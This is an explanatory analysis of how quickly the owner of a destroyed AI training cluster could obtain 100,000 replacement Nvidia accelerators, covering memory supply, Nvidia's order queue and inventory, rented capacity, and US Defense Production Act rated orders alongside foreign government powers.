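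Memory supply is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of delay in replacing 100,000 Nvidia accelerators if the owner has priority. A higher memory price is also unlikely to stop the order, because doubling the 2025 cost of the memory would add $440 million, about a tenth of the accelerators' 2025 price.

The shortage matters much more if the owner wants replacements without taking accelerators from anyone else. When designers use nearly all the HBM, every stack for the owner means one fewer for another customer, and faster logic fabrication or more packaging can't compensate for the missing memory. The shortage would also matter more after a loss of one million accelerators. Even with a tenth of world HBM output, supplying the memory would take most of a year, and many other companies would receive fewer stacks than they had planned for.

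Manufacturers could free some memory sooner by using shorter stacks, if the owner accepts accelerators with less memory. Switching wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM would help only after a full production cycle of more than half a year, and only if the manufacturer had spare machines for making the vertical connections and bonding the stacks. According to 董, SK Hynix warned in October that supply does not grow in proportion to investment and new factories, because HBM takes more production resources as it gets more complex.

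New factories take much longer. As of December 2025, Micron planned to produce the first wafers at its new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and to open a second factory there by the end of 2028. Even if Micron used those first wafers for HBM, the finished stacks would not be ready for TSMC until around the start of 2028.

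## Order queues, inventories and diverted deliveries

Nvidia decides which customers get the accelerators that its suppliers make, unless a government orders it to put one buyer first. Without such an order, the owner of a destroyed cluster has to persuade Nvidia or another customer to give some up. At late-2026 rates, taking 100,000 accelerators out of one quarter's output would reduce the other customers' deliveries by about 5 to 8 percent. The main obstacle is that nearly all of those customers want more accelerators than they are getting.

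### How Nvidia allocates accelerators

Nvidia starts allocating accelerators long before they are built. Large customers tell it how many they expect to want over the next year or two, and it uses these forecasts to reserve wafers, packaging and memory. It has to pay for much of this supply even if the demand disappears. Nvidia has said in its annual reports that it places orders it can't cancel and pays deposits to secure supply, because lead times for some parts have exceeded a year.

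These supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). They had reached $390 billion by November, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If Nvidia spends about 28 cents on supplies for each dollar of sales, as it expects to next year, $390 billion would support sales of roughly $1.4 trillion.

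Most of this supply is for the next few years. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) divides July's $279 billion into $92 billion for the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion for fiscal 2028, $88 billion for fiscal 2029 and $12 billion for later years. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027.)

Customers then place purchase orders, and the largest orders take years to deliver. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million GPUs by July 2028, or about 250,000 a quarter. Kress also said that some customers with strong credit had received extra time to pay for large purchases shipped over several quarters. So a big buyer doesn't always have to prepay for its place in the queue, but one with weaker credit is more likely to need a deposit or a financial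 backer.

Customers' orders to Nvidia are less firm than Nvidia's orders to its suppliers. Nvidia has warned investors that customers may cancel or delay purchases at short notice, and construction delays are a common reason to do so. On the August call, Huang said customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. If a building is late, the customer can't install its accelerators, and Nvidia can offer them to someone else.

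Nvidia also has considerable discretion in allocating accelerators. Huang told investors in February 2024 that the company tries to allocate them fairly and to avoid sending them to data centers that aren't ready. That policy would benefit an owner with another powered building, but if an owner had lost its only suitable building, Nvidia might not move its order forward until it had somewhere to install the chips.

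Wealth alone does not guarantee a buyer priority. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's Jensen Huang to dinner and begged him for GPUs. A financial connection to Nvidia might help more. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI developers and is guaranteeing some of their financing, so it could lose money if one of them lost a large cluster and couldn't recover. But Nvidia would have to weigh that risk against angering the customers whose chips it diverted, many of whom buy far more chips than the developer does.

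### Lead times and the queue in 2026

A quoted lead time, the wait a seller tells a customer to expect between order and delivery, mostly measures the queue. The bank UBS estimated in early 2024 that the lead time for Nvidia's H100 had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months. It fell because more supply had arrived and shortened the queue, not because factories had become half a year faster.

The shorter lead time was also less than the roughly 24 weeks it takes to turn a blank wafer into a finished B300 package, and an H100 goes through the same main steps. Nvidia could quote such a short lead time because it starts making accelerators before customers have ordered all of them. So a quoted lead time can be much longer than the production time when chips are scarce, and shorter when they aren't.

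Nvidia doesn't publish a lead time for the B300, and a single figure would not mean much. Amazon's deliveries are scheduled over two years, while a small company may buy a few servers from whatever stock a distributor has. Nvidia's statements to investors about supply and demand are the best public evidence about the queue.

In August, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, although customers' forecasts implied that it would double. For every $100 of revenue in fiscal 2027, customers would want $200 worth of products in fiscal 2028 and Nvidia could supply $170 worth, or 85 percent of demand. *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026) mistakenly gives the forecast growth rate as the share of demand that Nvidia could meet.

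Supply has improved slightly since then. In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast to about 75 percent, as Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Growth at that rate would meet about 88 percent of demand if customers' forecasts had not changed, but they may well have risen too. On December 1, Kress said that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). She had said in August that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028.

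These figures may overstate the shortage. Customers who expect to receive only part of what they request have a reason to request more, and Nvidia benefits when investors believe demand is strong. But Huang said growth without supply limits "would be a lot higher." Kress said every cloud Nvidia serves was using all its Nvidia accelerators, which suggests that much of the unmet demand is real.

A gap of this size would lengthen the queue by about two months over the year if Nvidia filled orders in the sequence it received them. With demand of 200 and supply of 170, 30 would remain undelivered at the end of the year. Delivering them at the same rate would take 30/170 of a year, or about nine weeks. With supply of 175, clearing the backlog would take about seven weeks.

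In dollars, the same gap is about $106 billion. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, counting its forecast for the final quarter. Growth of 75 percent would bring it to $741 billion the next year, while doubling would bring it to $847 billion, and customers would go without the difference. At the 2025 price, 100,000 B300s cost $4.3 billion, or 0.6 percent of what Nvidia expects to sell that year. Nvidia could easily fit the order in if it chose to, but other customers would be waiting for products worth about 25 times as much.

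A new buyer without priority might wait about a year for its first delivery. Lead times reached 11 months in the 2023 shortage, and Nvidia expects the present shortage to last at least another 14 months. An existing large customer would wait much less time because it already has accelerators on the way.

### Accelerators in Nvidia's inventory

The owner can either join the back of the queue or find accelerators that suppliers have already made or nearly finished. Many exist, but almost all have a user or a buyer.

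| Source | Approximate size | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's finished Blackwell accelerators | 600,000 in January 2026 | Customers about to receive them |
| Nvidia's accelerators in packaging or testing | 900,000 in January 2026 | Customers due to receive them within about two months |
| Unsold H200s | 700,000 at the end of 2025, probably far fewer now | Possibly nobody, if still unsold |
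| The owner's own deliveries | About 250,000 a quarter for a buyer like Amazon | The owner's other sites |
| Another company's deliveries | Depends on the company | That company |
| Accelerators the owner uses to serve customers | Often several times the loss, for a leading developer | The owner's users |
| Accelerators in specialist AI clouds | About 2.8 million by the end of 2026 | Other tenants |

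The first two figures come from Nvidia's accounts. In January 2026 the company had $8.8 billion of finished goods and another $8.8 billion of work in process, both valued at what they cost to make. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes that data center accelerators make up 70 to 80 percent of each.

To convert these values into numbers of chips, we need a cost per accelerator. At the prices and yields used so far, a B300's parts cost about $7,000: roughly $4,400 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, $900 for the logic dies and $600 for smaller components. Three-quarters of the finished goods comes to $6.6 billion. Subtracting $2.45 billion for unsold H200s leaves $4.15 billion, or about 600,000 B300s.

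Work in process is harder to convert into a number of accelerators, because a pair of logic dies waiting for packaging has cost Nvidia much less than a nearly finished accelerator. If 70 percent of the units had reached packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, $6.6 billion would pay for about 900,000 accelerators in packaging or testing, plus logic dies for nearly 400,000 more. Nvidia's output rate in late 2025 gives a lower estimate of 630,000 in packaging or testing, but output was probably higher by January.

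Both counts may be too high because some of the inventory consists of boards and complete systems, which cost more than the accelerators alone. Even if the true numbers were half as large, Nvidia would have had several times as many accelerators as the owner lost.

However, most of these accelerators were on their way to customers rather than held in reserve. At its late-2025 rate of sales, Nvidia would have sold 600,000 finished chips in less than eight weeks, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia ships most finished goods and nearly finished chips within about a quarter. Nvidia could send the owner 100,000 accelerators from this inventory almost at once, but it would then be 100,000 short on deliveries due to other customers over the next few weeks.

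Nvidia's inventory grew 48 percent in value, from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion at the end of July (Nvidia, 2026), but the company didn't say how much of it was finished. Kress attributed the increase to preparations for the launch of Vera Rubin, and memory had also become much more expensive, so the number of accelerators probably grew by less than 48 percent.

An owner who wants B300s can probably still find them. According to Shilov, Vera Rubin brought in only about $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the quarter that ended in October.

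### The unsold H200s

Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025. No customer was about to receive them, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once the US government allowed it.

An H200 has the same peak 8-bit performance as an H100, so an owner would need about 253,000 H200s to match 100,000 B300s. The stock was nearly three times that size. But the replacement cluster would need about 31,600 eight-GPU servers instead of 1,390 racks, and its accelerators would draw about a quarter more power in total, so they might not fit in a building designed for B300s.

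Few of these H200s seem to have gone to China by mid-2026. Nvidia said that H200 products shipped to Chinese customers under US licenses made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue, or less than $890 million, in the quarter that ended in July. If each H200 sold for $25,000, that was at most about 36,000 chips, or 5 percent of the reported stock. Nvidia's forecasts exclude sales of data center accelerators to China.

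Nvidia may have sold many of the others elsewhere, since its customers outside China were short of computing power. Its July balance sheet doesn't show whether it did, because it gives only one total for all inventory. Nvidia also turned to Amkor to package more H200s, which suggests that it didn't see them as surplus. An owner who lost a cluster in December 2026 could not count on finding hundreds of thousands of them unsold.

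Epoch AI estimates that the 2025 export ban on the H20 left Nvidia with between 600,000 and 700,000 unsold chips. But an H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's 8-bit performance, so the whole stock was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, less than half the computing power of 100,000 B300s.

Stranded inventory is the best source of replacements for an owner, because buying it takes few accelerators away from other customers. But inventory is stranded only by accident, and Nvidia has good reason to sell it quickly.

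### Deliveries meant for another site or another company

The simplest source for a large company is its own incoming deliveries. Amazon could send five weeks' worth of its new GPUs to the damaged site without anyone's permission. (If Nvidia's figure counts dies instead of packages, Amazon would need about ten weeks' worth.) This achieves only gross replacement, because the GPUs would no longer go to the sites they were meant for.

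OpenAI could do something similar. Nvidia says OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030. It also expects a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, which works out to roughly 2.8 kilowatts per GPU. At that ratio, 12 gigawatts is about 4.2 million GPUs, and 100,000 would be less than 3 percent of them. A company with no further orders can't recover this way.

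To recover without delaying its own projects, the owner has to get deliveries meant for another company. It could buy that company's place in the queue, but the price might be high. Huang said in August that he had heard data centers now earn back their cost in less than a year, and he put the cost of building one at about $60 billion per gigawatt. If so, a month's delay costs the customer about $5 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's newest accelerators need about 0.28 gigawatts per 100,000, so delaying that many by a month would cost about $1.4 billion. A three-month delay would cost about as much as 100,000 B300s did in 2025.

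Huang sells this equipment and was repeating something he had heard, so a delay may cost much less than he said. Still, fairly compensating customers who give up their deliveries could add a large fraction to the owner's bill. The owner would pay least for deliveries from a customer whose building is behind schedule.

In June 2024, CNBC reported, based on internal Nvidia emails, that Elon Musk had diverted Tesla's accelerators in late 2023. According to a memo from that December, he had 12,000 H100s intended for Tesla sent to X, his social media company, which shared computing resources with his AI company, xAI. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 H100s that X had ordered for January and June.

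CNBC reported that the change delayed the delivery of more than $500 million of GPUs to Tesla by months. That is about $42,000 for each of the 12,000 GPUs, but an H100 typically sold for $25,000 to $30,000 at the time. The total probably includes servers and networking, or more GPUs than the memo mentioned.

Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on because an extension to its Texas factory wasn't finished, so they would have sat in a warehouse. If that's right, Tesla lost little until the building was ready, and its shareholders bore any loss after that. The swap moved X up the queue by one to six months and moved Tesla back, without creating any more accelerators.

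The diversion was small compared with the loss of a whole cluster, since 12,000 H100s have about as much computing power as 4,700 B300s. The diversion was also unusually easy because Musk ran both companies and did not have to negotiate a price. But the memo described the H100s as already shipped, which suggests that a seller and two willing customers can reassign accelerators at a very late stage.

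If no customer agrees to wait, Nvidia would have to choose whose deliveries to delay. Cloud companies with the largest data centers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue in the July quarter. Taking all 100,000 accelerators from this group over one quarter would reduce its deliveries by about 8 to 14 percent. Smaller customers might have less power to resist a delay, but they would also be more likely to go out of business because of it, especially if they had borrowed money to buy the accelerators and needed rental income to repay it.

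### Rented and redeployed accelerators

An owner can also recover computing power by renting accelerators from specialist AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, by the hour or under contracts that last for years. Nvidia expected the neoclouds it supplies to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. At 2.8 kilowatts per accelerator, 8 gigawatts is enough for about 2.8 million accelerators, and 100,000 would be less than 4 percent of that total.

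Renting 100,000 accelerators would cost about as much as buying them. At an illustrative $5 an hour each, the rent would be $12 million a day, or $4.4 billion a year. The larger problem is that other customers are already using the accelerators. A cloud company could give the owner capacity as contracts expire or as it opens new sites, but it would have to pay to break existing contracts. Customers who rent by the hour have the least protection and would probably lose access first.

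Nvidia also rents computing capacity. It says that in July it had $29 billion of agreements for cloud services, including $8 billion for fiscal 2028. It uses these services for work such as designing chips and developing its own AI models. At $5 an hour per accelerator, $8 billion would rent about 180,000 accelerators for a year. Nvidia could lend some of this capacity to an important customer without breaking a promise to anyone else, but its own research would slow down.

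A developer that mainly cares about training can move accelerators from serving users to training models, which could take days instead of months. If OpenAI had lost 100,000 B300s in 2025, it could have used its remaining 85 percent to protect its most important training run by cutting back elsewhere. Users would have had slower answers, lower usage limits or fewer products, and OpenAI would have lost revenue.

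How many accelerators a company can switch from serving customers to training depends on which chips it uses for serving. Nvidia's racks can do both, and the company promotes them on that basis. Huang described many custom chips as built only for serving. A developer that serves its models on such chips would have fewer accelerators to switch to training in an emergency, although it might already have more of its Nvidia chips doing training.

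### Why scattered accelerators aren't a cluster

Together, these sources could give an owner 100,000 accelerators in a few weeks. The accelerators might be spread across 20 different buildings, which is fine for serving users but a serious problem for training.

In the usual method of training, each group of accelerators processes a different part of the data and calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All the groups then combine their results before starting the next step. For a model with one trillion parameters, the results take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Every site has to send and receive roughly that much at every step.

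Suppose two sites need 10 seconds to compute each step. With a connection of 10 terabits a second, the exchange takes 1.6 seconds, and the accelerators spend 86 percent of their time computing. With a connection of 400 gigabits a second, the exchange takes 40 seconds, and they spend only 20 percent of their time computing. Engineers can reduce this delay by sending early results while the accelerators are still computing, but at most 10 of the 40 seconds can overlap with the computing.

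Developers often divide a single layer of a large model among many accelerators, which must exchange data many times within each step. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, so this traffic has to stay inside a rack or a building. Each site therefore needs enough well-connected accelerators to hold at least one full copy of the model.

Linking a few large sites is practical. Nvidia sells networking equipment for connecting several campuses, and an owner with two sites of 50,000 accelerators and fast fiber between them could come close to the performance of one cluster. Other training methods need less communication between sites. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of accelerators trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. But an owner who had planned a training run for one cluster would have to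 change and retest its software, and a mixture of B300s, H200s and other chips would make this harder because the fastest chips would have to wait for the slowest.

Renting from many companies also means copying the model onto machines its owner doesn't control, which gives thieves more places to steal it from.

A developer with other large clusters can avoid most of these problems by renting scattered accelerators to serve its users and training on the connected clusters this frees. It would still have to find and pay companies with accelerators to spare, but it could resume its largest training run without waiting for a new cluster.

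## Whether a government can put one buyer first

The US government could probably move the owner of a destroyed cluster to the front of Nvidia's queue within weeks, or within days if officials treated the loss as an emergency. It has no such power over the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the parts. To speed up production there, it would need the companies or their governments to cooperate.

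A government has three ways to help, and they differ in whom it can command and how soon chips arrive.

| Power | Who must obey | When it could produce chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering deliveries of finished accelerators | Nvidia and other US sellers | Days to weeks |
| Reordering production | US companies and plants on US soil; others only if they agree | One to six months, depending on how far along the chips are |
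| Creating capacity | Usually nobody, because the government pays companies to build | About a year or more |

Without government help, the owner can't simply outbid other customers. In November 2026 Nvidia told investors that it charges all customers on the same terms and allocates supply first to those with sites and funding ready (刘蕊, *英伟达财报电话会*, 2026).

### How a rated order works

The main US law on this subject is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to put orders for national defense ahead of other work. For most industrial goods, including chips, the Commerce Department runs this priority system under Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The details below follow the September 2025 text of *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the eCFR, the Code's online edition.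 The eCFR records changes to Part 700 in July 2026, so some details may now differ.

A rated order is a purchase order with one of two ratings, DO or DX. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. The Commerce Department can also issue a directive, an instruction to a particular company that outranks a DX order.

A company that receives a rated order for something it normally sells must accept it, even if it has already promised all its output to unrated customers. It must delay those customers' orders if that is the only way to meet the delivery date. Under the rules, this includes taking items that are "being processed or ready for delivery" for someone else, so a rated order covers both finished accelerators and those still in packaging.

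The order must give a specific delivery date, and "as soon as possible" doesn't count. The buyer can't use a rating to get chips earlier than it needs them, so an owner could justify an early date only if it still had a suitable building with power. If Nvidia couldn't meet the requested date, it would have to offer the earliest date it could meet.

A supplier can refuse a rated order if the buyer doesn't meet its usual terms of sale and payment, so a rating doesn't help an owner who can't pay. A supplier can also refuse to sell an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years, which matters for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. If Google has sold some TPUs to outsiders in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the number or share of production it sold, whichever is greater.

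A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the order can set a limit as short as six hours. These waits add up because each company has to place rated orders with its own suppliers. Suppose the owner orders from a US server manufacturer, which orders accelerators from Nvidia, which orders memory from Micron. If each company took the full 15 working days before passing on the order, Micron's answer would come after nine weeks. With six-hour limits, it would come in less than a day.

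A large customer might not need a new order, because the rules allow an authorized buyer to add a rating to an existing one, which then gets priority from the day the supplier receives the change. Nvidia would also have to use components from its own stock if it couldn't buy more in time. It could then place DO-rated orders within 90 days to replace them. Drawing on stock would help with HBM, since Nvidia had enough in January 2026 for around 330,000 B300s.

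The criminal penalty for deliberately disobeying is small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance. Section 707 of the Act protects anyone who obeys an order under the Act from liability for resulting damages. If Nvidia delivered late to Microsoft because of a rated order, Microsoft would struggle to win a breach-of-contract claim.

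In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the legal protection in Section 707 of the Defense Production Act could cover informal government requests as well as formal orders. The court overturned an award to Eastern Air Lines, which had sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War, when the government wanted military production to come first. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Section 707 gives companies a defense against claims but does not require the government to repay them if they lose. Nvidia would therefore still face some risk from customers who could sue in foreign courts.

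### Whether a private AI cluster would qualify

The Act's definition of national defense includes energy, space, homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration," as well as the military. The rules define critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security.

The owner of a destroyed cluster would have a good case for priority if the cluster ran services for banks, hospitals and government agencies. The case would be weaker if the cluster only trained the company's next model, because its loss would not interrupt any service. The government could still argue that falling behind a rival in AI would damage national security. Officials would make that judgment, and courts tend to defer to them on national security.

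The owner of a private cluster would normally ask the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for a written determination that rebuilding the cluster supports national defense. The owner would also need permission from the Department of Commerce, or an agency acting for it, to rate its orders. The rules set no deadline for either decision. These decisions are probably the least predictable part of the process because they depend mainly on how much the administration wants the cluster rebuilt.

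A cloud company that lost a cluster used for Pentagon work would probably have to apply for permission before rating an order for new accelerators, though the military work would make its case easier. A defense contractor can automatically rate its orders for parts that go into the product it delivers, but it usually needs specific authorization to rate orders for computers it will use itself or for replacing a plant.

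Rivals could argue against approval because the rules list gaining a competitive advantage among the reasons officials may decline to help a company with priorities. If OpenAI lost a cluster and the government gave it accelerators meant for Anthropic, OpenAI could say it was only recovering what it had lost, but Anthropic would still be worse off.

Another legal test is probably less of an obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the president can use Title I only after finding that a material is scarce and essential and that defense needs would otherwise seriously disrupt the civilian market. Commerce's rules apply this test only to actions that control the general distribution of a material among civilian buyers. One order for 100,000 accelerators, about 5 to 8 percent of a quarter's output, probably wouldn't count as such an action.

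An order for one million accelerators might, since it would take all of Nvidia's output for 41 to 73 days at late-2026 rates. For a loss that large, Commerce might instead use allocation orders, which let it reserve capacity for certain uses or limit how much each use gets. Commerce would first have to write a plan that assesses the effects on civilian customers, and it would have to spread the burden fairly among suppliers.

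### Whether the Act is in force

In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but most of it was due to expire on December 11. Congress had moved the expiry date from September 30 in a temporary funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), which the president signed on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

Another extension seems likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that Congress hadn't passed a new funding measure, but that lawmakers expected one lasting until February or March. That measure would renew the Act only if Congress included a separate section to do so, as it did in the September law.

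The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense: from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. During the second lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but they could arguably still place new rated orders under existing rated contracts. That exception would help the Pentagon more than a private owner, who would probably have no such contract.

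The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists four provisions of the Act that have no expiry date, including the protection from liability and the section on voluntary agreements. That section lets competitors coordinate with government approval and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. Nvidia and the cloud companies could therefore agree to lend accelerators to the owner even while the rest of the Act has lapsed, though setting up a new agreement could take longer than Congress would need to renew the Act.

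H.R. 7688, a House bill, would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit the president's use of Title I to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The president can declare a national emergency quickly, so the new condition would cause little delay after a major attack. It would be a bigger obstacle after an accidental fire at one company's site.

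### Following a rated order through the supply chain

Ratings have no legal force outside the United States. The table shows where this affects an order for B300s.

| Company | Part in making a B300 | Must it obey a rated order? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs, buys parts for and sells it | Yes |
| TSMC in Taiwan | Logic dies and CoWoS packaging | No |
| TSMC in Arizona | Some Blackwell logic dies | Yes |
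| SK Hynix and Samsung | HBM, mostly in South Korea | No |
| Micron | HBM, mainly in Taiwan and Japan | The US parent, yes; its foreign plants are less certain |
| Amkor | Some packaging, mainly in Asia | The US parent, yes; its foreign plants are less certain |
| Foxconn and Wistron | Racks, in several countries | Only at their US plants |

Nvidia is the most useful company on this list because it chooses which customers get its accelerators, and the easiest for the US government to compel because it's a US company. A rated order requires Nvidia to change which customers get the accelerators, but TSMC doesn't have to do anything differently.

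Nvidia can assign unfinished accelerators to the owner, as well as the finished chips in its warehouses. In January 2026 it had about 900,000 accelerators in packaging or testing, mostly at plants in Asia. Nvidia has already bought this supply, so it doesn't need to ask TSMC to put one company ahead of another. It can also ask TSMC to make B300s before other Nvidia products in the capacity Nvidia has booked.

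If Nvidia needs more capacity than it has booked, TSMC would have to delay other customers' work to start extra B300 wafers or move them ahead as hot lots. A US priority rating doesn't require TSMC to do that, and it doesn't require SK Hynix to give Nvidia memory promised to AMD.

The government might get around this by giving orders to TSMC's customers. North American customers account for about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and Apple, AMD and Broadcom are US companies. A Commerce directive can require a company to stop using materials or facilities for one purpose and divert them to another. In principle, Commerce could tell AMD to give up some of its CoWoS capacity, and Nvidia could then ask TSMC for it. TSMC would have to agree to the swap, but it would have little reason to refuse with Nvidia ready to pay for the capacity. This would be an unusual and aggressive use of the Act, and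 AMD would certainly object.

A rated order could put the logic wafers for 100,000 B300s first at TSMC's Arizona plant, but that wouldn't be enough, because the dies would still need Korean memory and, for now, packaging in Taiwan. The 5,000 wafers would take about a week to make at the 20,000 a month that TSMC originally planned for its first factory there.

The US Defense Department has signed "security of supply" arrangements with 16 countries, including South Korea and Japan, that let it request priority delivery from their companies. The eCFR describes the help that US buyers can get this way as informal. By their terms, the arrangements apply to Defense Department contracts and orders, so they could help replace a Pentagon cluster but not a private one.

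Taiwan isn't on the list, so the US government would have no standing arrangement for the logic dies and most of the packaging. It would have to ask TSMC or Taiwan's government directly.

### Export licenses as an indirect lever

Export controls reach further abroad than rated orders. Many US rules cover chips made abroad with American technology or equipment, so Washington can block shipments of accelerators from Taiwan to certain countries even though it can't tell TSMC which orders to fill first. Blocking a sale leaves Nvidia with accelerators to sell to someone else, but doesn't assign them to the owner. Washington could then use a rated order to decide who gets them.

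Stopping sales to China, the obvious first step, would free few chips. Nvidia sold at most about 36,000 H200s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July 2026. That many H200s have about as much computing power as 14,000 B300s.

Diverting chips meant for other countries could free more. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each. Redirecting deliveries of that size would replace up to 70 percent of the lost cluster. But it would anger two governments that had negotiated for those chips, and other countries would have reason to doubt later US approvals.

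US lawmakers have tried to give American buyers a permanent advantage. The Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its annual defense bill in October 2025. The act would have required companies to offer advanced accelerators to US customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia opposed the proposal, and Congress left it out of the final law that December.

Commerce then applied a similar idea to export licensing, agreeing in January 2026 to consider applications to sell H200s to China case by case. Exporters had to certify that the sales wouldn't delay US orders or take foundry capacity away from US customers, and Commerce capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Conditions like these favor US buyers as a group but don't help one of them get chips before the others.

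Export rules are still changing. In November, 刘蕊 listed new US export controls among the uncertainties facing Nvidia, and Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee national security and export issues. Because Nvidia depends on export licenses for future sales, it would probably cooperate with an urgent government request even if no law compelled it to.

### What other governments can do

The European Union copied part of the US approach. Under the EU Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023, the European Commission can issue priority-rated orders for chips, but only after EU governments have activated a crisis stage, and only to supply critical sectors. The orders bind chip factories that accepted this duty in return for a special legal status or public money. The Act protects companies that obey from breach-of-contract claims, as US law does.

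Even in a declared crisis, the Commission could do little for an owner who needs B300s, because no European factory makes the logic dies, the HBM or the CoWoS packages. Europe's law is better suited to chips for cars and industrial machines.

Taiwan's government is in the best position to put one buyer first, because TSMC does most of its advanced manufacturing on the island. Its mobilization law lets it direct industry, but the law is meant for war and emergencies affecting Taiwan, and a fire in a US data center is very unlikely to qualify. Taiwan can also restrict exports, which could stop chips from going to another country but couldn't make TSMC produce them sooner. Its best tool is probably persuasion, since it owns about 6 percent of TSMC and has a seat on its board.

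South Korea's government has stronger powers on paper. A 2022 law on strategic high-tech industries allows it to adjust companies' production and supply for a limited time during a serious disruption. The law is meant to protect South Korea's own economy, so moving a US company ahead of SK Hynix's other customers would be far from its intended use, especially if one of those customers was Korean.

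Japan relies mainly on subsidies. It has paid for new chip factories on the condition that they respond when supply is tight, but what it supplies for a B300 is mostly substrates and some of Micron's memory.

### What happened in earlier shortages

The closest precedent for asking Taiwan to favor certain buyers comes from the car chip shortage of 2021. Carmakers had cut their chip orders early in the pandemic and lost their places in the queue to makers of phones and computers. That January, Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, to ask for help. The United States and Japan made similar requests.

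Taiwan's government passed the message on to its chipmakers but didn't order them to do anything. TSMC said within days that it was reallocating capacity and expediting car chips through its factories. In May its chairman, Mark Liu, said the company would meet its customers' minimum needs by the end of June. TSMC also said it would make about 60 percent more microcontrollers, the type of car chip in shortest supply, than in 2020.

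Taiwan and TSMC took only days to agree, but carmakers waited about five months for even partial relief because TSMC still had to make the chips. The wider shortage lasted much longer. In September 2021 the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of it.

An order for 100,000 B300s would be easier to put first than the carmakers' orders in 2021 in some ways. It needs only 5,000 logic wafers, less than 3 percent of what TSMC's 5-nanometer family produces in a month, and only one type of accelerator, while carmakers were short of many chips from many suppliers. But the car chips made up only about 3 percent of TSMC's revenue, and the customers who gave up capacity in 2021 weren't the carmakers' direct competitors, whereas in 2026 TSMC would be taking packaging capacity from one AI company to help another.

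The best-known recent uses of Title I also came during the pandemic. On March 27, 2020, President Trump ordered his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators. The government signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators on April 8. GM delivered the first that month and the last around the start of September. The order's effect is hard to measure because GM had begun working with the ventilator maker Ventec before the order.

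A less famous case is more like taking over packaging slots at a chip factory. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for a serious eye disease. Its contractor, Catalent, had canceled Horizon's production slots because rated orders required it to make COVID-19 vaccines first. Horizon had almost no Tepezza to sell in the first quarter of 2021, and supply resumed only in April. The rated orders moved capacity within weeks, even though Catalent had guaranteed it to Horizon in a firm contract.

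US priority ratings also caused trouble abroad. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Biden to lift an "embargo" on raw materials. Rated orders had put American vaccine makers first for filters and other scarce supplies, though the United States hadn't formally banned exporting them. Nine days after the request, the US government promised to send India materials.

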